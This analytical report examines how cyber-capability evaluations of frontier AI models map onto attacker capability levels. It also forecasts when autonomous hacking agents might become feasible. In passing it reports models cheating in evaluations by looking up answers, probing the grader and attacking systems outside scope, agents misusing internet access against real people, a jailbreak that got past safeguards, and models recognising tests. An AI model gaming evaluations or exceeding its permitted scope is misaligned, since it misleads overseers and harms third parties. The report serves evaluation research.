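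Token budgets and attempts are only partly interchangeable. One attempt with 100 million tokens uses as much compute as ten attempts with 10 million each. But since no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, the ten shorter attempts would probably all fail. A report of "ten attempts" is therefore incomplete without the token budget for each attempt.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for some comparisons, because without any limit the latest models solve so many narrow tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon. The limit is useful for tracking progress, but it's a poor basis for judging what attackers can do, because they can afford far more tokens. AISI's average run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 in early 2026, so even RAND's amateur, with $1,000, could pay for many runs. The high-budget score is therefore nearly always the right starting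 point for estimating an attacker capability level. A low limit also understates the progress between models, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

### What counts as success

A hidden flag makes scoring simple, but a model can sometimes get it without doing the intended work. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating tried it in some runs. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that attempts were detected in 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview, the lowest rate, and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, the highest. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

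AISI reads transcripts before publishing capability results to check that cheating hasn't inflated them. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in its figures. Scores from an evaluator who doesn't check transcripts deserve less trust. Looking up an answer gives no evidence of a model's hacking ability, while breaking into the evaluator's own servers shows some hacking ability, but not the ability the task was meant to measure.

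Failed runs can also be misleading. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026 that compared a new range with an existing one across seven models. Mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task without going outside its scope, so a failure in one of those runs is weak evidence about the model's skill. The agents also had open internet access, which was then standard in AISI's range tests. AISI has since tightened that access, so range results from before and after the change come from different conditions.

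Scoring rules vary even more among developers' benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that on ExploitBench, a task earns full credit if any of five attempts ends with the model running code of its choice. Astra's score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that every attempt succeeded.

OpenAI's concern that Astra had seen the flaws in training also had some basis. On one task, Astra couldn't turn the supplied flaw into a working exploit, so it used a different known flaw that it recalled. A real attacker could do the same if the target had both flaws, but the result is poor evidence that Astra can build an exploit for a flaw it has never seen. OpenAI's newer set of flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended, is the better test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39% on it. The drop from 100% may be partly due to a change in scoring, because OpenAI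 describes the newer results as rates of code execution and doesn't mention partial credit.

ExploitGym, a larger benchmark of 869 known flaws, has a similar name but stricter scoring. The model must run code on the target and retrieve a flag, and a second AI agent must confirm that the model used the intended flaw. The model gets no credit for partial progress.

### Real software and hardened targets

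Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on simulated operations and on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, using Irregular's results and two of OpenAI's own tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | Challenges solved |
| CyScenarioBench: ten long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% | Average success rate |
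| CyScenarioBench | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Scenarios solved at least once |
| Evasion tasks | 51% | 52% | Average success rate |
| SRE-Bench: working out how 262 programs function | 68.7% | 99.2% | Programs fully solved in at least one of four attempts |
| Sandbox Bench: 22 targets, nearly all with previously unknown flaws | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | Targets successfully exploited |

The improvement was large except in evasion, which is the closest of these measures to a test against a defender. The evasion result comes from a suite of only 22 tasks that also covers two other skills. AISI planned in May 2026 to add active defenses to its ranges, but the ranges still had none in July. Zero Energy, its newest range, has stronger security controls that make the network harder to break into, but these controls alone don't reproduce a security team that notices an intruder and responds. Most published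 range scores therefore don't show whether a model could stay hidden for the months that an OC3 operation can last.

Difficulty labels need the same care here as on AISI's tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* groups the FrontierCyber challenges by how difficult people expected them to be, which differed from how difficult they proved for the models. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were almost flat, at 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges.

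Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts saw Astra break both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Differences in setup help explain the different results. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting, the targets' source code and up to 64 copies working as subagents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

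The browser attack first worked after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some of the released product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The operating system attack took less than 12 hours. The two companies' results don't contradict each other. The OpenAI setup is probably the more realistic of the two for an attacker with money, but it may be far too generous for one who has only a few hundred dollars or can't see the target's source code.

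Some published results give too little detail to translate into an attacker capability level. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. To infer anything about an attacker from that comparison, a reader also needs Mythos 5's scores and the conditions under which it was tested.

### Results with safeguards switched off

AI developers, like government testers, switch off safeguards for cyber evaluations, and Anthropic describes this as standard. The Astra results that OpenAI published before launch came from a less restricted version that it offers to approved defenders, not from the default product.

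The better the safeguards work, the more such scores overstate what an ordinary customer can get. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its restrictions) that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch. An attacker who had that jailbreak before the update could have come close to the unrestricted results without stealing anything.

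## Judging whether a task score reflects operational capability

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people use it to measure. A spelling test is a valid measure of spelling but a poor measure of whether someone can write a novel. Similarly, a model that regularly exploits flaws in web applications during a cyber test has shown that it can exploit such flaws, but this is much weaker evidence that it can run an operation, which is what RAND's levels describe.

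A solved task shows that a model can run an operation only if the model used the skill the evaluator meant to test and that skill carries over to other targets. The model must also be able to combine that skill with others over weeks or months on a defended network.

A task score may not even measure the intended skill. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) cites an audit that found validity failures in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks. On some, an agent could pass without the ability being tested, and on others the grader gave credit for wrong answers. Hidden flags make credit for wrong answers less likely in cyber tests, but grading errors can also lower a score. Anthropic found that it had marked some successful answers as incorrect on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks.

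A large number of successes can also make a skill look broader than it is. Anthropic tested exploit writing on 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox browser, with five attempts at each. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs, whichever group it started from, so the 250 attempts came close to being repeated tests of two problems. When Anthropic removed those two bugs and reran the test, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. Overall, it exploited four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. Its lead therefore didn't depend on the two original bugs, but the original score was poor evidence of how many kinds of flaw it could exploit.

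### Why a score can overstate capability

Narrow tasks test skills in isolation, but an operation needs many successes in a row. A model that succeeds at each of ten independent steps 80% of the time would complete all ten in only about 11% of attempts. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of 19 papers, warns that capture-the-flag tasks may not fully represent real penetration testing, in which hired professionals attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 80% on isolated vulnerability tasks but completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Newer models have closed much of the gap between the two kinds of task.

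Allowing retries without penalty also raises scores. In the ten-step example, one retry per step would raise the success rate from 11% to 66%. On a real network, an attacker may not get a second try. This matters most for an attacker who wants one particular thing, such as one company's model weights. An attacker who will take any victim is less affected, because they can try again on another target.

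Most tasks also contain a flaw that the evaluator knows is exploitable. A real attacker might spend weeks on a target with no flaw they can exploit, and has to decide when to give up. The FrontierCyber challenges use real products with no planted flaws, so models can't assume that an exploitable flaw exists. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the products also keep their usual defenses, and models aren't told where to look. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's isolated vulnerability tasks but solved 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges. The planted flaws can't explain the whole difference, since the real products were probably harder targets in other ways too.

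The effect of live defenders is harder to measure. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI teams defended their own machines while attacking each other's. Of 23 matches, 12 were draws, and captured flags decided only 3 of the 11 wins. But draws can result from weak attackers as easily as from strong defenders, and the study used Claude Sonnet 4, which is now an old model. More recently, scores on Irregular's evasion tasks were flat between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the older GPT-5.5 did no worse, scoring 54%. Operations that depend on staying hidden may therefore have gained much less from recent models than the models' exploit scores suggest.

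Starting inside the network matters more for some levels than for others. Except for insiders, RAND's OC1 to OC3 attackers start with no access to the target, so a range that supplies a foothold skips a stage they would have to complete. For an insider, or a criminal who has bought access, the test starts at about the point where a real attack would.

A model may also have seen the test or its solutions in training, which evaluators call contamination. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* notes that the published Cybench results for some older models include a downward correction for this. Copying an answer during the test has a similar effect. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability* (2026) audited 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks and checked its automatic detector against 53 hand-labeled runs on a science benchmark. In 38 of those 53 runs, the model had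 copied the answer from a source. This result shows how badly copying can distort a score, though it isn't an estimate for cyber tests. Private tasks are the usual remedy, but outsiders can't inspect them.

### Why a score can understate capability

A poor agent program can hide a model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, notes reports that outside groups built better software around some models and revealed greater cyber abilities than pre-release tests had measured. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Mythos Preview was the only model that ran its own code on a target when using ExploitBench's standard agent program. Another model did so for 2 of the 41 flaws, but only with a proprietary agent program. Evaluators can reduce this underestimation by trying several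 programs and reporting the best result, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* does for FrontierCyber.

Low token or time budgets understate capability, as weak elicitation does. The standard ExploitGym test ends after two hours, but few real attackers would stop that soon.

Most tests also leave the model without a human partner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model may fail at something a person could easily do. A pop-up window or a CAPTCHA might stop a web agent, for example. If that is the only step in thirty that the model can't do, it can't complete the attack alone, but it might with help from a patient amateur. The missing partner therefore matters most for an uplift claim, while missing stages and defenders matter most for a replacement claim.

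Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) expresses a common view when it calls strong capture-the-flag performance "necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world offensive uplift." Reflection AI tested Beam, its open-weight model, on 50 of Irregular's tasks, all in isolated environments. The tasks didn't cover hardened real-world targets or keeping access to a system after breaking in, so strong performance on them is clearly not sufficient evidence of real-world uplift.

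It is harder to defend the claim that success on these tasks is necessary for operational capability. Reflection AI says that better agent software could raise the scores substantially, so a failed task doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. A model that never captures a flag by itself might also help a person fix attack code or search stolen files. Success on these tasks is therefore closer to being necessary for a claim that the model can replace a human attacker than for a claim that it can help one.

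Reflection AI describes Beam as handling routine work reliably, but Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy tasks, while most of the other models solved all or nearly all of them. The report also describes expert-level tasks as "essentially out of reach" for the models it compared, but the suite had only one such task, and one of the models solved it.

### What capability scores leave out

A more basic objection is that even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't measure risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, assess risk in the usual way, by asking what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad it would be. A benchmark measures whether a model can carry out a particular attack, but that only partly determines how often the attack would happen, because attackers also have to want to use the model. Their choice depends on whether it saves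 money, lets them attack more victims, is easy to use and helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts the model, whether the attack is new and how many new attackers the model brings in.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint center saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been able to write fluent emails since late 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing. They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincingly a model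 writes does not measure the skill these scammers need.

The phishing data are now old. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology. If so, the absence of a rise in 2023 is weak evidence about 2026. Their critique also applies less to a level statement than to a claim about risk, because a level statement concerns what an attacker could do with a model and can be true even if few attackers ever use the model that way.

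The bottleneck argument does apply to level statements, however. If an amateur fails because he has no infrastructure, he stays at OC1 even with a model that writes perfect emails. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), similarly compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder, some already in place, and considers which missing rungs the model supplies. An evaluation should therefore specify the attacker, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the obstacles that remain.

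The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difficulty of reliably assessing AI cyber capabilities "a major evidence gap". Data on real attacks don't easily fill that gap. According to the report, incident reports rarely let analysts confidently attribute a change in attacks to AI, since the change may have other causes.

### When a test becomes too easy

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are near the highest achievable and no longer reliably distinguish the models. A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models reach human performance, because models that match people can still differ from one another.

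Cybench is the clearest cyber example. It has 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions, and *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that the first human team to solve each task took between 2 minutes and 25 hours. According to Irregular, the top score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had run only 35 of the tasks on Mythos Preview, and that the model had solved each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic now considers Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models.

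Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both scored 100% on Cybench, so any rule that converts Cybench scores into attacker levels must give them the same level. But on ExploitGym, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw on 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 on only 15. A perfect score can show that a model is at least as capable as the test requires, which may be enough to support a claim about a low level. But it can't rule out a higher level or measure further progress.

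When models solve nearly every task, small score differences can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. When Irregular first tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model solved all 22 medium and hard isolated tasks at least once. GPT-6 Astra later solved 20 of the 22, although it was much stronger on the harder suites.

The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. Epoch AI reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60–70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code in the default setting. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 27% of the solvable tasks, compared with 17% of all tasks. A reader who assumes that every task is solvable would underrate the model and might not notice when the benchmark saturates.

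Harder tests may not stay hard for long. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues presented ExploitBench as one of two new benchmarks difficult enough to measure Mythos Preview, which managed to run its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws. About four months later, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on it. Scores on private tests can rise quickly too. On the hard tier of Irregular's isolated tasks, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late fall.

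Saturated tests may still be of some use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that the transcripts of correctly solved tasks contain information about capability even when the scores no longer differ. For example, two models might both capture the flag, but one might go straight to the flaw while the other tries many other approaches first. This difference could help rank them, but someone would still have to work out what it means for an attacker.

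### Tests built from real attacks

Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to test whether a model can coordinate all the steps of an attack. *CyScenarioBench* explains that Irregular studies real incidents and extracts the attackers' decisions and the constraints they faced. It turns these into attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It then builds new environments that present the same kinds of choices, so a model can't succeed by remembering the original incident.

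The benchmark distinguishes between single tasks, sequences of steps along one branch of a tree, and full campaigns with several possible routes. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, or simulated employees the model can try to deceive. The evaluators also record how a model fails, such as by losing track of the network or pursuing a dead end.

The table compares Irregular's results for OpenAI models on its isolated vulnerability tasks, CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber.

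| Model | Isolated vulnerability tasks, average success | CyScenarioBench, average success | FrontierCyber, challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 80% | 0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first assessment | 91% | 28% | 19 of 197 (10%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the comparison with Astra | 85% | 27% | 34 of 226 (15%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 59% | 86 of 226 (38%) |

From GPT-5.2-Codex to Astra, the isolated score rose by only 20 points, while the scenario score rose from zero to 59%. An analyst looking only at isolated tasks would have missed most of the improvement in the ability that an operation needs. In the two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol, the isolated score differs by six points between assessments, so a gap of that size between two models may mean very little. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cautions that measures of cyber capability are "not a common scale", and the percentages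 in different columns shouldn't be averaged or treated as interchangeable.

Other developers' models also varied widely on CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI collected average scores of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. It confirmed with Irregular that results from different companies were comparable. On these scores, the benchmark was far from saturated in mid-2026, but Astra's 59% suggests that may soon change.

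CyScenarioBench is probably a more valid measure of operational capability than isolated tasks are. But it has only about ten scenarios, so a few can change the average substantially. Irregular acknowledges that simulated environments can't fully reproduce real defenses and human behavior, and that the benchmark doesn't yet properly cover several AI agents working together. Building scenarios from known incidents may also bias the benchmark toward attacks that were detected, and the quietest attacks, which matter most at OC4 and OC5, are likely to be missing.

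FrontierCyber uses real targets, so success is direct evidence that a model can break a product people use. But breaking one product is only part of an operation, and a model could do well on FrontierCyber without being able to plan a long campaign.

Realism also matters because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Reflection AI notes that a model can recognize a test without saying so.

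### Whether scores predict success on real systems

Assessing construct validity partly requires judging how closely a test resembles an operation. Predictive validity is easier to check in principle, because it requires only that scores predict later operational performance.

A convincing study would use several models' existing scores to predict how often each model would succeed in authorized attacks on real organizations. Separate teams would then carry out the attacks with equal budgets, against security staff who had no warning, and publish both successes and failures. If the scores were valid, the higher-scoring models would do better, and attacks with a predicted success rate of 30% would succeed about 30% of the time.

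The study should check the predicted rates as well as the ranking, because assigning a capability level is a claim about absolute ability. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* argues that ranking agents is more defensible than estimating their absolute ability, but knowing that one model is better than another doesn't show whether either has reached OC3.

The study would also need more than two or three models. If scores had no predictive value, two models would still finish in the predicted order half the time by chance, while five would do so only once in 120 times.

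No public study appears to have done this for whole operations. Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra comes closest. Astra's average score on CyScenarioBench was about 2.2 times Sol's, and it solved about 2.5 times as many FrontierCyber challenges. The similar gains on simulated attacks and real products are encouraging, but the comparison covers only two models from one developer, tested at about the same time, and FrontierCyber doesn't measure complete operations.

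*CyberGym*, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects, provides weaker evidence. Work on it also led to the discovery of 34 zero-days, so the skill it tests carries over at least partly to unknown flaws, but a model with twice the score wouldn't necessarily find twice as many.

A full study would be difficult to run because organizations would have to let AI agents attack their working systems. That is hard to permit given AISI's experience in 2026, when agents used their internet access against real people. Records of criminal attacks are a poor substitute because failed attempts often go unnoticed and investigators may not know which model, if any, an attacker used.

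## Converting task performance into skilled labor-hours

Cyber test results and RAND's OC levels can both be expressed in hours of skilled work. But a model's time horizon is the length of a single task, while an OC level implies a total for the whole operation, so comparing the two directly can make a model look far weaker or stronger than it is.

### How to estimate a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, developed the method for software tasks, and AISI uses it for cyber tasks. The method starts with timing skilled contractors, who have about five years of experience on average and attempt each task as fast as they can, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026),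 which reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks, reports that people typically made about four attempts per task and that METR had to rely on an expert's figure for 29% of the tasks.

The AI model then attempts the same tasks, with six runs at each in METR's case. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by β. The horizon at a success rate q is the value of t at which the curve passes through q:

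log₂(t_q) = (α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β

At 50% success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so the 50% horizon is longer than the 80% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

That factor can be large. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on METR's tasks and an 80% horizon of 55 minutes. The ratio is about 7.2, which implies a β of about 0.49. On the same curve, GPT-5.2 would succeed 90% of the time only at tasks of about 17 minutes, and 99% of the time only at tasks of about 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them. For attack steps that allow only one try, the 50% horizon greatly overstates the length of task the model can reliably complete.

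Like an average pass rate, a 50% horizon averages over tasks, so a model's chance of solving a particular task of that length may be far from 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times are also biased, because METR's contractors come to each task without background knowledge, much like a new hire, and take longer than someone who already knows the system. An attacker who has spent two months inside a network may get as much done in an hour as a contractor would in several.

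### How fast horizons are growing

In AISI's cyber tests, the 50% horizon rose from under 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, which it described as an upper bound. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. That raises the implied growth in horizons from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold a year. Leaving out any single model moved the revised estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

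In July 2026, AISI reported a 14-hour horizon for the best models with 50 million tokens per task. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite was 12 hours as of May, so unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the 14-hour figure is extrapolated from shorter tasks.

METR's software trend has sped up too. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time for models' time horizons at 196 days (about 6.4 months) for 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder task set, so it isn't directly comparable with earlier METR figures. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human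 times in the new set are estimates. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, since two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time.

Translating results into OC levels depends more on the length of the time horizon than on its growth rate, and the length is less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

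The statistical uncertainty is also widest for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

Equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of cyber tasks, some of the growth in AISI's early horizons was easier to achieve than it looks.

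### The OC levels in hours of work

RAND describes durations in words such as "several weeks", so converting its levels into hours requires assumptions. The table uses an 8-hour day, a 40-hour week, a 160-hour month and a 1,900-hour year, and counts everyone on the team as working full time at RAND's ceiling for the level.

| Level | People | Assumed time per person | Total labor |
|---|---|---|---|
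| OC1 | 1 | 3 to 5 days | 24 to 40 hours |
| OC2 | 1 | 3 to 5 weeks | 120 to 200 hours |
| OC3 | 10 | 3 to 6 months | 4,800 to 9,600 hours |
| OC4 | 100 | 1 year | About 190,000 hours |
| OC5 | 1,000 | 2 years or more | Several million hours |

The largest proportional jump is from OC2 to OC3, or from a lone professional's labor to a syndicate's. OC2 involves about five times as much work as OC1, but OC3 involves 40 to 48 times as much as OC2, which is more than five doublings. These totals leave out work done before the operation, such as building infrastructure. For a state, that work may represent decades of effort.

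Comparing the hours in the table without also comparing skill would be a serious mistake. The 20 hours of expert work in The Last Ones fit within OC1's 24 to 40 hours, but RAND's OC1 attacker is an amateur, and no amateur has the skill to do that work. Forty hours of an amateur's time can't replace 20 hours of an expert's, and even 400 might not be enough. The overlap in hours therefore doesn't show that a model able to finish the range has reached OC1.

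Comparing the same 20 hours with OC3 is misleading in the other direction. The work requires the skill of an OC3 team but amounts to only 0.2% to 0.4% of that team's labor. Neither comparison establishes a capability level. The result does support the claim that the model can supply about 20 hours of expert work in one connected sequence, on a network like that one. An hours figure is useful for translation only if it comes with the skill level of the people whose hours it counts.

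### The longest task and the total amount of work

A 9,600-hour operation is not the same as a 9,600-hour task, because METR counts work as one long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Debugging a complex system may be a single long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

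Some parts of an attack operation are easier to divide among agents than others. An attacker can split a search for flaws in 500 programs among 500 agents, because none of them needs to know what the others found. Working through a single unfamiliar network is harder to divide, because each step depends on what the previous one revealed. The attacker therefore needs enough agents to supply the total labor, with a time horizon long enough to complete the longest task that can't be divided.

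Suppose an operation takes 4,800 hours, of which 480 must happen in sequence and the other 4,320 can be divided freely. With n equally fast workers, the time needed is:

T = 480 + 4,320 / n

Ten workers would need 912 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work. A hundred would need about 523 hours and a thousand about 484, so adding copies beyond the first hundred would save little time. AI agents can also work around the clock, and METR finds that they are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Both advantages shorten the calendar time, but neither helps a model that stops following its plan partway through the 480-hour sequence.

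The attacker could instead break the sequence into shorter tasks, such as 24 tasks of 20 hours each. If a model succeeds at each task 80% of the time, it has about a 0.5% chance of completing all 24 without a failure. If someone notices every failure and can safely rerun the failed task, finishing all 24 takes 30 attempts on average. Where retries are safe, a person who understands the work well enough to check it can therefore get much more work out of a model than its horizon suggests.

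Measuring only total labor would greatly overstate what current models can do. A model with a 14-hour horizon at 80% success could supply 9,600 hours of expert work in about 860 attempts at 14-hour tasks. That equals the labor of a full OC3 team, but it would be enough for an OC3 operation only if the operation could be split into independent 14-hour tasks.

### Forecasting autonomous OC3 agents

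In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy used time horizons to estimate when highly autonomous cyber-capable agents might become feasible. Such agents must run at least OC3-equivalent operations without human supervision. The institute compared current horizons with how long attacks take. On average, intruders move from the first compromised machine to another in about 48 minutes and steal data about three days after getting in. Whole campaigns last months or years. These durations include waiting, so they don't convert directly into labor-hours. Still, they suggest that models can already handle many individual actions but would need much longer horizons to run a campaign alone.

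The institute set its target at 50% success on a one-month task, which it counted as 192 working hours. The number of doublings needed is log₂(target ÷ current horizon), and multiplying that by the doubling time gives the wait in months. GPT-5.2's horizon on software tasks is 6 hours 34 minutes, which is 4.9 doublings short of the target. At seven months per doubling, reaching the target would take 34 months, until late 2028. For hacking skills, the institute started from AISI's cyber horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025, which is 7.2 doublings short. At eight months per doubling, the horizon would reach the target in the second quarter of 2030. The institute used both trends because such an agent would need software skills to keep itself running as well as the ability to hack.

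Both trends have since sped up. The table repeats the calculation with newer figures.

| Starting horizon | Success rate | Doubling time | Doublings to 192 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: 6 h 34 min, December 2025 (the institute) | 50% | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| Software: 27 h, November 2026 | 50% | 3.6 months | 2.8 | About September 2027 |
| Cyber: 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 (the institute) | 50% | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |
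| Cyber: same start, newer trend | 50% | 4.7 months | 7.2 | Spring 2028 |
| Cyber: 14 h with 50 million tokens, July 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 3.8 | About the start of 2028 |

The newer trends bring the software date forward by about a year and the cyber date by about two years. The software date may be too early. An increase from 6 hours 34 minutes to 27 hours in about 11 months implies a doubling time of roughly five and a half months, although the change in METR's tasks makes this comparison rough. At that slower rate, models would reach the target in early 2028.

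The last cyber row shows how little the data constrain the answer. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons were as wide for cyber tasks as for GPT-5.2 on software, an 80% horizon of 14 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 100 hours. The institute's target would then be less than one doubling away, and models would reach it around the end of 2026. But AISI's longest narrow task was 12 hours, so nobody has tested this. Extending GPT-5.2's software curve to 192 hours gives the model about an 8% chance of finishing a month-long task, which is hard to believe.

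The forecast date depends as much on the target horizon as on the trend. The institute's 192 hours are only 2% to 4% of the 4,800 to 9,600 hours of labor in an OC3 operation. Requiring a horizon as long as the whole operation would be too strict, because the ten people in an OC3 team divide the work. It would take another 4.6 to 5.6 doublings and move the newer software date to the first half of 2029. Matching one person's share, 480 to 960 hours, would take 1.3 to 2.3 doublings beyond 192 hours and put the date in the first half of 2028. Even that target may be too strict, since few people spend six months on a single indivisible task. The institute also considered a six-month target, which moved its own dates to between 2030 and early 2032.

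Requiring a higher success rate would also delay the date. If the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons were as wide as GPT-5.2's, models would reach 80% success on 192-hour tasks about 2.8 doublings after reaching 50%, or ten months later on METR's latest trend.

These forecasts also assume that results on tidy test tasks carry over to messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with data on how well models do real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes and 9 minutes. A gap that size equals about five doublings, or a year and a half at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The gap may not apply equally to every part of an attack. Writing an exploit resembles a test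 task because the exploit either runs or it doesn't, but choosing a target or deciding when to lie low is much closer to the office work in Naam's comparison.

Both sets of tasks omit several abilities that an autonomous agent would need, including staying hidden for months, coordinating many copies and adapting to an opponent. The institute notes that such an agent would be possible only once the slowest of the necessary abilities had developed. That could be operating a computer through its screen, which the institute expects to matter for reconnaissance. METR found that time horizons for this kind of work were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, though growing at a similar rate. If that gap persists, computer use would trail software by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which is about three to four years if horizons double every seven months, or a little under two years if they double every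 3.6 months.

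## Converting task performance into attacker budgets

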